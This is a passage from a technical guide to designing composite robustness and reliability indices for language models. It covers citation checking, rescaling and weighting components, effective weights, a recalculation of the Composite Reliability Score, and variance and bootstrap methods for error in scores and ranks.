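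The share of invalid references also varies with their topic and age. DeepSeek's invalid rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in another area. Across all models, 27.61% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. So a model can improve its score by citing older, famous papers, even if they are not the best sources. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of everyday use, because people more often want a citation for a particular argument than a list of references on a topic.

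The same software performed very differently on published papers. Xu and colleagues ran it on 2.2 million citations from 56,381 conference papers, and it flagged 2,530. Manual checks confirmed that only 739 of these (29%) were invalid and that 1,301 were real sources. Fabricated references are rare in published papers, so false alarms make up a larger share of what the software flags. The same will happen with better models, which fabricate fewer references, so a designer who reuses a citation checker on them should repeat the manual check on the new data.

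Language models are a poor substitute for a database lookup when checking references. Xu and colleagues asked the 13 models, with online search enabled, to classify 50 valid and 50 invalid references. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate model, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly all the references, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

Matching titles can't show whether a source supports a claim; someone has to read the source. Donaldson and colleagues' verifiability criterion comes closer to testing support. It covers whether a citation is real, traceable to an accessible resource and relevant to the point. Seventeen practitioners of life cycle assessment provided 168 reviews of answers from 11 models. They drew coloured boxes around the citations to sort them into four groups: correct and relevant, non-existent, real but irrelevant, and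 real but inaccessible to the reviewer. Sources in the last group, such as paywalled papers, may support the claim, but many readers can't check them.

Some models in that study invented up to 40% of their citations. Reviewers marked none of the citations from Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models as invented, but the samples were so small that Donaldson and colleagues conclude only that the rate for those four is probably below about 10%. Expert reading measures support better than software does, but it is expensive, and a component based on it will have wide margins of error.

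The names of two components in the study could mislead anyone who reuses them. The printed formula for the "hallucination score" divides the number of correct citations by the total, so a higher score would mean fewer hallucinations. The "robustness" criterion is the share of answers without inaccurate or misleading information across several types of task, which most other studies would call accuracy.

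## Rescaling, weighting and combining the components

Component scores come in different units, and higher is better for some components but worse for others. A flip rate of 20% is a failure rate, for example, while 60% citation support is a success rate. Scores may also range from 2% to 90% across models on one component and only from 3% to 6% on another. The designer has to reverse some scores so that higher is always better, put the components on a common scale, give each a weight and combine them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes these steps for indices that rank countries, and they work the same way for models.

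Reversing a component so that higher scores are better is usually simple. A failure rate can be subtracted from 1. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on data science tasks, multiplies error scores that have no upper limit by −1.

### Rescaling

Different ways of putting a column on a common scale can give very different results. The table below shows this for expected calibration error, which groups a model's answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The errors come from Salla and colleagues' ten models. The table lists only four of them, but the rescaled values are recalculated from the errors of all ten.

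| Model | Calibration error | Fixed bounds | Min–max | Distance from worst | z-score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.031 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.040 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.044 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.31 | 8 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.99 | 10 |

With fixed bounds, the designer chooses a lowest value a and a highest value b before testing, and the rescaled score is (x − a)/(b − a). A model's score then changes only if its own results change. *Socio-Foundation* (2026), which tests how well models simulate individual people, uses fixed bounds. Here the bounds are 0 and 1, so the score is 1 minus the error. The drawback is that all four models score between 0.94 and 0.97, so the column will hardly affect their ranking.

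Min–max rescaling uses the same formula but takes a and b from the worst and best models in the group. *TML-Bench* does this separately for each competition and time budget. The OECD handbook warns that outliers can distort the result and that the method stretches columns with a narrow range. In the table, a difference of about three percentage points in calibration error fills the entire scale.

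A z-score is a value's distance from the group average divided by the standard deviation, so every column has the same spread. Ranks are not distorted by outliers, but they discard the distances between models. For example, Mistral-7B is one rank below Kimi K2 and one rank above LLaMA-3-7B, but its error is 0.004 higher than Kimi K2's and 0.013 lower than LLaMA-3-7B's.

All these methods except fixed bounds make a model's score depend on which other models are in the group. Salla and colleagues score each model by its distance from the worst one, 1 − error / largest error. Removing Falcon-7B would make LLaMA-3-7B the worst model, with an error of 0.057. Mistral-8x22B's calibration score would then fall from 0.50 to 0.46 and LLaMA-3-7B's from 0.08 to 0. Removing LLaMA-3-7B as well would lower Mistral-8x22B's score to 0.30, even though its error would be unchanged.

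Adding a model to the group can reverse the order of two others. Suppose model A has a calibration error of 0.03 and a robustness score of 0.70, and model B has 0.04 and 0.78. The calibration score is 1 minus the model's error divided by the worst error in the group. If the worst error is 0.062, the average of the calibration and robustness scores is 0.61 for A and 0.57 for B. Adding a model with an error of 0.20 raises A's average to 0.775 and B's to 0.79, which puts B ahead.

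One compromise is to take the bounds from real models and then keep them fixed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives each evaluation a weaker reference model, whose score maps to 0, and a stronger one, whose score maps to 1. Scores outside that range are kept, so a model can score 1.1 or −0.2. The report notes that totals are directly comparable only if they use the same references. *JANUS* (2026), which tests AI research agents, sets the worst baseline method at 0 and the best at 0.5, leaving the upper half of the scale for agents that beat every baseline.

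Rescaling the original and altered tests separately can also hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose three models answer 90%, 80% and 70% of questions correctly in the original wording, and 60%, 50% and 40% after rewording. Min–max rescaling of each set gives 1, 0.5 and 0 both times, so the 30-point loss disappears. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a proposal for measuring general intelligence in AI, avoids this by setting the scale on the unaltered test and using the same scale for every altered one.

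Relative changes also need care because they depend on the starting score. A rise from 2% to 4% is a 100% gain, while a rise from 80% to 84% is a 5% gain, even though it adds more correct answers. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) reports that its method improved scores by an average of 36.1% over direct prompting across 19 pairs of model and benchmark. It notes that this figure averages relative changes, which can be large for pairs with low starting scores.

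### Averages and what they hide

Most indices use the arithmetic mean, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes as the default in prominent test suites such as GLUE and MMLU. The robustness score in *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), for example, is the plain mean of five stress tests, each scaled from 0 to 1. A mean is easy to understand, but it lets a strong component make up for a weak one. The usual alternatives do this less:

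| Component scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The geometric mean of k scores is the k-th root of their product. The harmonic mean is k divided by the sum of their reciprocals (1/x). It penalises imbalance between scores more than the geometric mean does. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), a study in which models reconstruct scrambled text, uses a harmonic mean to combine robustness to different orderings with robustness across types of sentence structure. The paper's reason is that a robust model should do well on both.

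The choice of mean also affects which components developers have most reason to improve. Under the arithmetic mean, raising any component by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the score of the first model in the table. Under the geometric mean, raising its 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.063, but raising a 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.022. The OECD handbook makes the same argument about countries, which have more incentive to work on their weak areas if the index is geometric.

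*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on specifically to reach the top of a leaderboard based on arithmetic means. A model that trails the leader by an average of d across m tests has to raise its scores by m × d in total, so the developer has to target the smallest number of tests whose possible gains add up to that amount. In an index with five components, a model that trails by 0.04 needs to gain 0.20 in total, and it could gain all of that on one component without becoming more robust in the other four.

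If any component is zero, a geometric mean makes the whole index zero. Min–max rescaling and distance from the worst model both give a zero to the worst model on each component, so the worst-calibrated model would score 0 overall however robust it was. Z-scores can be negative, and the geometric mean of negative numbers may not exist. Designers who want a geometric mean should therefore use fixed bounds. Dividing all the scores on one component by a constant doesn't affect a geometric ranking, because every model's index changes by the same factor. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which compares the software that connects models to their tools, uses a geometric mean and repeats the calculation with an arithmetic mean as a check.

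No published index seems to combine exactly the four robustness components: perturbation stability, out-of-distribution stability, contradiction handling and adversarial resilience. The closest may be the robustness tests in *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for medical models, which cover consistency, adversarial attacks, out-of-distribution data and colloquial language, but not contradictions. To combine the four, a designer could measure each on a fixed scale from 0 to 1 and take the fourth root of their product. This approach probably conflicts with *From Checklists to Clusters*, which argues that a single robustness score risks conflating different phenomena. It proposes three separate indices for stability under changed test conditions, whether learning lasts and whether repeated attempts reduce errors.

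### Minimum thresholds

Even a geometric mean can hide a serious weakness. A model with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3 has a geometric mean of 0.65 and ranks above a model that scores 0.6 on all three components. If the 0.3 is for resistance to attacks and the model will handle medical records, most buyers would choose the second model or reject both.

To prevent this, the designer sets a minimum threshold for each critical component. A model that falls below any of them gets no index score, only a note of which threshold it missed. *JANUS* similarly checks whether an agent's submission is valid separately from how well it scores, and Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average.

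The threshold should apply to the raw measurement, such as "no more than 5% of attacks succeed in 100 attempts". A threshold on a min–max score would always fail the worst model in the group, even if all the models were excellent. It also helps to set the threshold before looking at the results, since choosing it afterwards can make almost any model pass or fail. With a 5% threshold, a model at 5.1% fails and one at 4.9% passes, although the difference may be noise. The designer can mark models near the threshold as undecided until more data is available.

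The OECD handbook also discusses methods that never let one component compensate for another. These compare countries in pairs and add up the weights of the indicators on which each country is ahead. Applied to language models, such a method would ignore the size of a lead. A huge lead on one component therefore couldn't outweigh small deficits on the others, but a lead of 0.001 would count as much as a large one.

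### The Composite Reliability Score

Salla and colleagues' Composite Reliability Score makes a good test case, because they print both the formulas and most of the measurements. They tested ten open models on five question-answering datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, medicine and multi-step reasoning. Each model gets three component scores, which they call pillars:

- calibration = max(0, 1 − calibration error / largest baseline error among the models)
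- robustness = 1 − average drop in accuracy / average accuracy on unaltered questions
- uncertainty = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5

To test robustness, they swapped characters in 5% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words), translated the questions into German and back, and replaced key words with synonyms chosen to mislead the model. The AUROC in the uncertainty formula is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher estimated uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing gives 0.5. They estimated uncertainty both by randomly switching off parts of a model over ten runs and by comparing three versions of it trained from different random seeds. They used whichever method gave the better AUROC, which was the comparison of seeds for every model.

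The index averages its three components. A score of 0.8 or more means "high" reliability, suitable for deployment with minimal supervision. Models that score from 0.6 to 0.8 have "moderate" reliability and need human oversight, and those that score below 0.6 are unsuitable for safety-critical uses.

The next table compares their printed figures with values recalculated from their formulas, using the printed calibration errors and AUROC values. The last column averages the recalculated calibration and uncertainty scores with the printed robustness score.

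| Model | Calibration, printed | Calibration, from formula | Uncertainty, printed | Uncertainty, from formula | Index, printed | Average of printed components | Average with formula values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
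| Llama 4 Scout | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

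Different weights can't fully explain why the printed index is too high for the bottom three models. LLaMA-3-7B's printed index is 0.57, but no weighted average of its components can exceed the highest one, its robustness score of 0.54. Falcon-7B's printed index of 0.52 is also higher than any of its components. Mistral-7B's correct average of 0.58 would move it from "moderate" to the lowest level.

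The calibration column is a bigger problem because it affects nine of the ten models. Mistral-8x22B's error of 0.031 is half of Falcon-7B's 0.062, so the formula gives 0.50, not the printed 0.91. Salla and colleagues write that the index uses predictions corrected after training, but the lowest corrected error they report for Mistral-8x22B, 0.025, gives only 0.60. Falcon-7B's printed score of 0.00 also fits its uncorrected error, since its lowest corrected error, 0.052, would give 0.16. The printed scores are close to what min–max rescaling would give if the highest error were 0.062 and the lowest about 0.028, so they may come from an earlier version of the formula.

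The uncertainty scores don't follow from the formula either. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 2 have the same AUROC, 0.852, but their printed scores are 0.64 and 0.71. DeepSeek R1 has the largest shortfall, with a printed score of 0.63 where the formula gives 0.76.

The robustness scores look odd, though we can't recalculate them because Salla and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy. Mistral-8x22B's score of 0.78 means it lost 22% of its original accuracy, but in the text they give its degradation as 6–7%. If those are percentage points, the model answered only about 30% of the unaltered questions correctly, which seems low for the best model in the group. If they are relative losses, its robustness score should be about 0.93.

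These errors affect the index's practical advice. With the formula values, no model reaches 0.8, so none would qualify for minimal supervision, and five would fall below 0.6. DeepSeek R1 overtakes Qwen3-235B, and MiniMax-Text-01 overtakes Llama 4 Scout. The broad ranking changes less than the scores do, since Mistral-8x22B stays first and the three smallest models stay last.

### Choosing weights

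The OECD handbook calls weights value judgements, whatever method produces them. Equal weights are the most common choice, but the handbook notes that they can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing others. The designer can instead ask experts to compare components in pairs or to divide 100 points among them, though the handbook recommends dividing points only for at most 10–12 components. In its example, an index of technological achievement, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with weights from pairwise comparisons.

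Statistical methods can also set the weights. Principal components analysis finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) point out in *Ratings and rankings* that such weights don't reflect what the designer considers important. A component that varies independently of the others tends to get a low weight, so verifiability could count for almost nothing in the index because it measures something different from robustness.

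Designers should choose the weights before they see the results, whichever method they use. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) sets its weights in advance at 40% for classification accuracy, 25% for stability, 20% for the relevance of retrieved passages and 15% for chance-corrected agreement. The stability term is 1 − 5σ, where σ is the average standard deviation of the score when the agent assesses the same text five times. The agent counts as stable if σ is below 0.10, a threshold also set in advance, at which the stability term equals 0.5. The paper describes the index as a convenience for comparing runs, not a validated measure, and reports the components alongside it.

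The designer also has to decide at which level to apply equal weights. Suppose an index contains six paraphrase tests and one citation test, which measures verifiability. Averaging all seven gives verifiability a weight of 14%, while averaging the paraphrase tests first gives it 50%. *Socio-Foundation* averages within each dataset, then across the datasets in each of five dimensions and finally across the dimensions, so a dimension with many tests doesn't count for more.

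### Nominal and effective weights

Components with equal nominal weights, the weights written in the formula, can still have unequal influence on the index. In a weighted average, these weights determine how much of a gain in one component offsets a loss in another. With weights of one third each, a gain of 0.1 in Salla and colleagues' calibration score offsets a loss of 0.1 in robustness. By their formula, 0.1 in calibration is a reduction of 0.0062 in calibration error, while 0.1 in robustness is a tenth of the model's original accuracy. The index therefore treats cutting calibration error by about 0.6 percentage points and keeping a tenth of the model's original correct answers as equal in value, although few buyers would consider them equal.

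A component's effective weight shows how much it contributes to the differences between models. The formula follows from how variance works. Let the index be y = w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ. The variance of y is its covariance with itself, where covariance is the average product of two columns' distances from their own averages. Replacing one y with the sum gives

Var(y) = Cov(w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ, y) = w₁Cov(x₁, y) + … + wₖCov(xₖ, y)

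Dividing both sides by Var(y) makes the terms on the right add up to 1. Each of them is an effective weight:

effective weight of component i = wᵢ Cov(xᵢ, y) / Var(y)

Since y is a sum, Cov(xᵢ, y) includes the component's own variance and its covariance with every other component. A component therefore has more influence on y when it varies widely or when it rises and falls with the other components.

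With equal weights, the calculation is short, because the weights cancel out. For Salla and colleagues' printed components, the variances (on the diagonal) and covariances are:

| | Calibration | Robustness | Uncertainty | Row total | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.09819 | 0.02672 | 0.03183 | 0.15674 | 62% |
| Robustness | 0.02672 | 0.00772 | 0.00863 | 0.04307 | 17% |
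| Uncertainty | 0.03183 | 0.00863 | 0.01194 | 0.05240 | 21% |

Each effective weight is the row total divided by 0.252, the sum of the three row totals. Calibration accounts for 62% of the variance in the index, almost twice its nominal weight, mostly because its scores range from 0 to 0.91 while robustness scores range only from 0.51 to 0.78. Calibration still accounts for 61% without the two weakest models, so they aren't responsible for its large share.

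The imbalance comes from the rescaling. The same nominal weights give very different effective weights if only the scale of the components changes:

| Scale | Calibration | Robustness | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 62% | 17% | 21% |
| Calibration as 1 − error, others as printed | 5% | 42% | 53% |
| All three as z-scores | 34% | 33% | 33% |

If calibration were put on a fixed scale, even Falcon-7B would score 0.62 and count as moderately reliable. That may be more sensible, since a model whose confidence is off by 6 points on average is not badly calibrated. To keep the printed scale and still give the components about equal influence, a designer would need nominal weights of roughly 13% for calibration, 48% for robustness and 39% for uncertainty.

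Z-scores work well here because the three correlations are similar, but they can't fix an imbalance caused by correlation. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications have an effective weight of 78%. Standardising would reduce this to a third. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, their effective weights after standardising are 39% each, and publications get 23%. A robustness index with two similar paraphrase tests and one citation test would have the same problem.

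Paruolo and colleagues have reservations about effective weights because these can be negative if a component falls while the rest of the index rises. They prefer to measure the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if one component were held fixed. If the component and the index are linearly related, this share is their squared correlation. For the Composite Reliability Score, it is 0.99 for calibration, 0.95 for robustness and 0.91 for uncertainty, which looks far more balanced than the effective weights of 62%, 17% and 21%.

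Models that do well on one of these components do well on the others, so any one of them predicts the index closely. The effective weights instead show which component produces the differences in models' total scores. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component's unique contribution to the variance is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated. Because these components are correlated, the 62% figure is best treated as a warning that the scale is lopsided, not as an exact share of importance.

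### Checking whether the choices matter

Since other designers could reasonably have made different choices, the OECD handbook recommends recalculating the index with other rescaling methods, weights and averages, and reporting how much the results change. Salla and colleagues did part of this by trying two other sets of weights. The first gave 50% to calibration and 25% each to robustness and uncertainty, and the second gave 20% to calibration, 50% to robustness and 30% to uncertainty. They report that the order of the top three and bottom three models stayed the same.

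With the components as printed, the first set of weights puts DeepSeek R1 slightly ahead of Qwen3-235B (0.7825 against 0.7800), though rounding could account for the difference. The second set lowers Mistral-8x22B to 0.79, just below the threshold for "high" reliability. It also emphasises robustness less than it seems to. Calibration has less than half the nominal weight of robustness, but its effective weight is still 46%, against 32% for robustness. Because the components are so strongly correlated, almost any weights would produce a similar ranking, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the weights are right.

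Salla and colleagues also left out one dataset at a time. The scores moved by less than 0.03 on average, and no model changed level. This tests whether the index depends on a particular dataset, but not whether it depends on a particular model, which is the main risk when the worst model sets the scale. *When Agents Fail* tests for dependence on a particular model by leaving out one model at a time and recalculating the reference scores from the remaining models.

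*FinTrace* (2026), which ranks 13 models on financial tasks that require tools, runs a broader set of checks on its ranking. Its overall score is the plain mean of nine measures, some calculated by software and others graded by a language model. The paper recalculates the ranking after dropping each measure in turn, after giving the two groups of measures equal weight, and after replacing the mean with the median, which one or two extreme scores can't pull up. The median ranking has a Kendall's τ of 0.974 with the original. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about one of the 78 pairs changed order.

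## Estimating the error in scores, ranks and correlations

A ranking can survive every reasonable change of weights and still change when someone repeats the test. A second version of the test could differ from the first in five ways:

- items: the designer could have picked other questions of the same kind
- paraphrases: each question could have had other rewordings
- runs: a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time
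- judges: another model or person might grade the same answer differently
- harness settings: the software that runs the test fixes the system prompt, the tools and the way it extracts answers, and another team's software would do this differently

Which of these count as error depends on what the score is used to claim. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. If a buyer cares only about the questions in the test, the choice of questions causes no error. A robustness index is usually used to make the wider claim, so its error has to include the variation caused by that choice.

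A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average. Most published error bars omit some sources of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors in safety rating and political labelling were 53–70% smaller than those that also included variation from the choice of judge and prompt.

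### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, estimates how much each source contributes. Suppose three models answer four questions, each in ten wordings, and the score is the share of wordings that a model gets right:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
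| Model B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Model B is average and question 1 is 0.2 easier than average, so we expect B to score 0.8 on it. B scored 0.9, which leaves 0.1 unexplained. This remainder may be a real strength of B on that question or just luck. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that only repeated trials can separate the two.

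The chapter's formulas compare the spread of the models' averages with the size of the remainders:

- model mean square = questions / (models − 1) × Σ(model average − overall average)² = 4/2 × 0.08 = 0.16
- remainder mean square = Σ remainder² / [(models − 1)(questions − 1)] = 0.12/6 = 0.02
- model variance = (0.16 − 0.02) / 4 = 0.035

The subtraction removes the spread that chance alone would give the averages. The generalizability coefficient, G, is then the share of the variance in the models' averages that reflects real differences between models:

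G = model variance / (model variance + error variance) = 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.02/4) = 0.875

Eight questions of the same kind would raise the estimate from 0.875 to 0.93. Question difficulty doesn't enter the formula, because every model answered the same questions and a hard one lowers all the scores. Difficulty would matter if the scores were compared with an absolute threshold, such as a minimum of 0.6. The estimate of 0.875 is very uncertain because it comes from only three models.

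### Where more data would help

With estimates for each source, a designer can predict how precise a different test would be before paying for it. If each question has its own paraphrases, the error variance of a model's average is

(model × question) / q + (model × paraphrase) / (q × p) + run noise / (q × p × r)

for q questions, p paraphrases of each and r runs of each paraphrase. "Model × question" is the variance that arises because some questions suit some models better than others. Suppose a pilot gives 0.06, 0.04 and 0.08 for the three sources, and 0.01 for real differences between models. The last column below is the smallest gap between two models that would be significant at the 5% level, 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

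| Questions × paraphrases × runs | Calls per model | G | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 × 1 | 100 | 0.85 | 11.8 points |
| 100 × 1 × 4 | 400 | 0.89 | 9.6 points |
| 100 × 4 × 1 | 400 | 0.92 | 8.3 points |
| 400 × 1 × 1 | 400 | 0.96 | 5.9 points |

If every call costs the same, adding new questions reduces the error most because q divides all three terms. But someone has to write and check new questions, while a model can produce paraphrases cheaply, so using four paraphrases of each question may reduce the error more for the same budget.

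Extra runs help when answers vary a lot between runs and the set of questions is fixed. For HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, Wang (2025) estimates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a gap between two typical models has to reach 11 points to be distinguishable from noise if the analyst treats their results as separate samples. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to 2–4 points.

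More questions can't reduce the error from a single judge who favours some models. If this favouritism has a variance of 0.002, it adds the full 0.002 to every row of the table. With 400 questions, G would then be 0.80 instead of 0.96, and no number of questions could raise it above 0.01/0.012, or 0.83. Three judges and 100 questions would also give a G of 0.80.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this ceiling for judges that score answers from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, a single current judge could never reach 0.80, and a 30-question test needed five judges to reach it. On Arena-Hard, one judge was enough. These figures depend on which judges the designer considers acceptable. Adding three weaker or redundant judges to the pool raised the number needed on MT-Bench from five to 25. Asking judges which of two answers was better nearly removed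 the ceiling, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

Rerunning the judge usually helps much less. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated models grading requests written by language learners. A typical combination of judge and prompt had a reliability of 0.93 across runs, but G was only 0.74 once the choice of judge and prompt counted as error. Five runs raised G to 0.78, while four calls spread over two judges and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

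Perfect agreement between runs can be an artefact. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated gradings were at first exact copies, because the service had stored the first reply and returned it again. The 2026 audit in *LLM Judges as Raters* traced 38–100% of the variation between repeated gradings to the chosen temperature. A designer can therefore make a judge look more reliable by lowering the temperature, without making its grades more accurate.

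The best allocation depends on the test. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three judges made up 43.8% of the error variance and prompt wording less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, the questions accounted for about 80%. A small pilot that varies all the relevant factors at once can show which contributes the most error in a given test.

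G also depends on the models in the pilot. A group that ranges from very weak to very strong has a large model variance, so G will be high even if the test can't separate the best few. The smallest detectable gap doesn't have this problem. Anand reports this gap as the main result because its margin of error was about 7%, while the margin for the model variance was over 100%.

### Intervals for the index and for ranks

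If the components come from separate questions, the error variance of a weighted average is the sum of each component's error variance times its squared weight. With equal weights and standard errors of 3, 3 and 9 points, the index has a standard error of 3.3 points, and the third component accounts for 82% of the error variance. That component could easily be a citation check that relies on expert readers, in which case more paraphrase tests would hardly reduce the index's standard error.

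For ratios, caps and geometric means, the bootstrap is easier than a formula. It imitates repeating the test by resampling the data:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every paraphrase, run and grade that belongs to each drawn question, and use the same draw for all models.
3. Recalculate the components, their rescaling, the index and the ranks.
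4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of a model's index values is its interval, and the middle 95% of its ranks is its rank interval.

When components use different sets of questions, the designer resamples each set separately. Salla and colleagues' 100 resamples are too few to estimate the interval well, because only two or three would lie beyond each end.

Drawing paraphrases individually would make the interval too narrow, because a model that fails one wording of a question will often fail the others. If results for five wordings of a question correlate at 0.5, the correct interval is about 1.7 times as wide (√(1 + 4 × 0.5)) as one that treats them as five separate questions. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals in pairs, with six pairs per topic, and keeping each topic's pairs together widened the intervals by 11–27%. In *Post-Training Recipe, More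 Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), where each row was a conversation between two models, the corresponding increase was about 50%.

The unit the analyst resamples determines what the interval covers. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects with 100 prompt variants. When they treated every pair of question and prompt as independent, the ranks were clear. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger population, three models could each have ranked fourth. The ranks were clear again when they treated the prompts as the sample, so prompt wording was not the main source of uncertainty. For an index meant to apply to new subjects, the subject-level interval is the right one, even though it separates the models less clearly.

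Rank intervals often show that first place is uncertain. *What Comes Next?* (2026), which scores systems that continue illustrated stories, resampled its 900 test items 20,000 times. The leader beat the runner-up in 89% of the resamples, and the runner-up's rank interval was 1 to 4. The same resamples can give an interval for the difference between two models' scores. Comparing models this way is better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores.

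The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when models are nearly tied. Suppose two models are equally good but one scored higher by luck on the original questions. The bootstrap resamples those questions, so the lucky model leads in too many of the resamples. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains, which makes the noise in each draw larger than the lucky lead.

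They applied this to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, with 173 models. The two tied leaders kept first place in 30.5% and 29% of draws, and the next model took it in 26.4%. Thirteen models were in the top tier, meaning their 80% rank intervals had at least one rank in common. Each draw contained only 268 tasks, so these intervals are probably somewhat too wide for the full benchmark.

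The top score also tends to overstate a model's true performance, because it is likely to have been raised by chance. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimate this excess at 0.9 percentage points for the SWE-bench leaders, which is more than the 0.8 points by which the median new record in 2025 beat the old one. Min–max scaling has the same weakness because its end points are the best and worst scores.

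### Too few models, and related ones

Resampling questions shows how precisely the test measures these particular models. Most checks of an index's validity rely on correlations between columns, where the sample is the set of models. With only ten models, those correlations would be imprecise however many questions each model answered.

The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation r uses Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. The analyst calculates z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and converts both ends back to correlations. For r = 0.50 and ten models, z is 0.549 and the margin is 0.741, which gives an interval from −0.19 to 0.86.

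| Models | Interval for r = 0.50 | Interval for r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

With ten models, a correlation of 0.50 between two components is compatible with both no relation and near-duplication. A correlation must exceed 0.63 to differ significantly from zero. Discriminant validity is even harder to establish because it depends on the difference between two correlations. Suppose an index correlates at 0.80 with another team's paraphrase test and at 0.50 with trivia accuracy. Over ten models, the interval for the first correlation runs from 0.34 to 0.95 and covers about half of the interval for the second. The analyst should resample the models, recalculate both correlations each time and report an interval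 for the difference.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of −0.16 over six models, with an interval from about −0.85 to 0.70, and rightly calls the result inconclusive rather than evidence of no effect. It calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.50 would require about 29 models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks. Ten models seem enough to distinguish strong agreement from none, but not a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.8.

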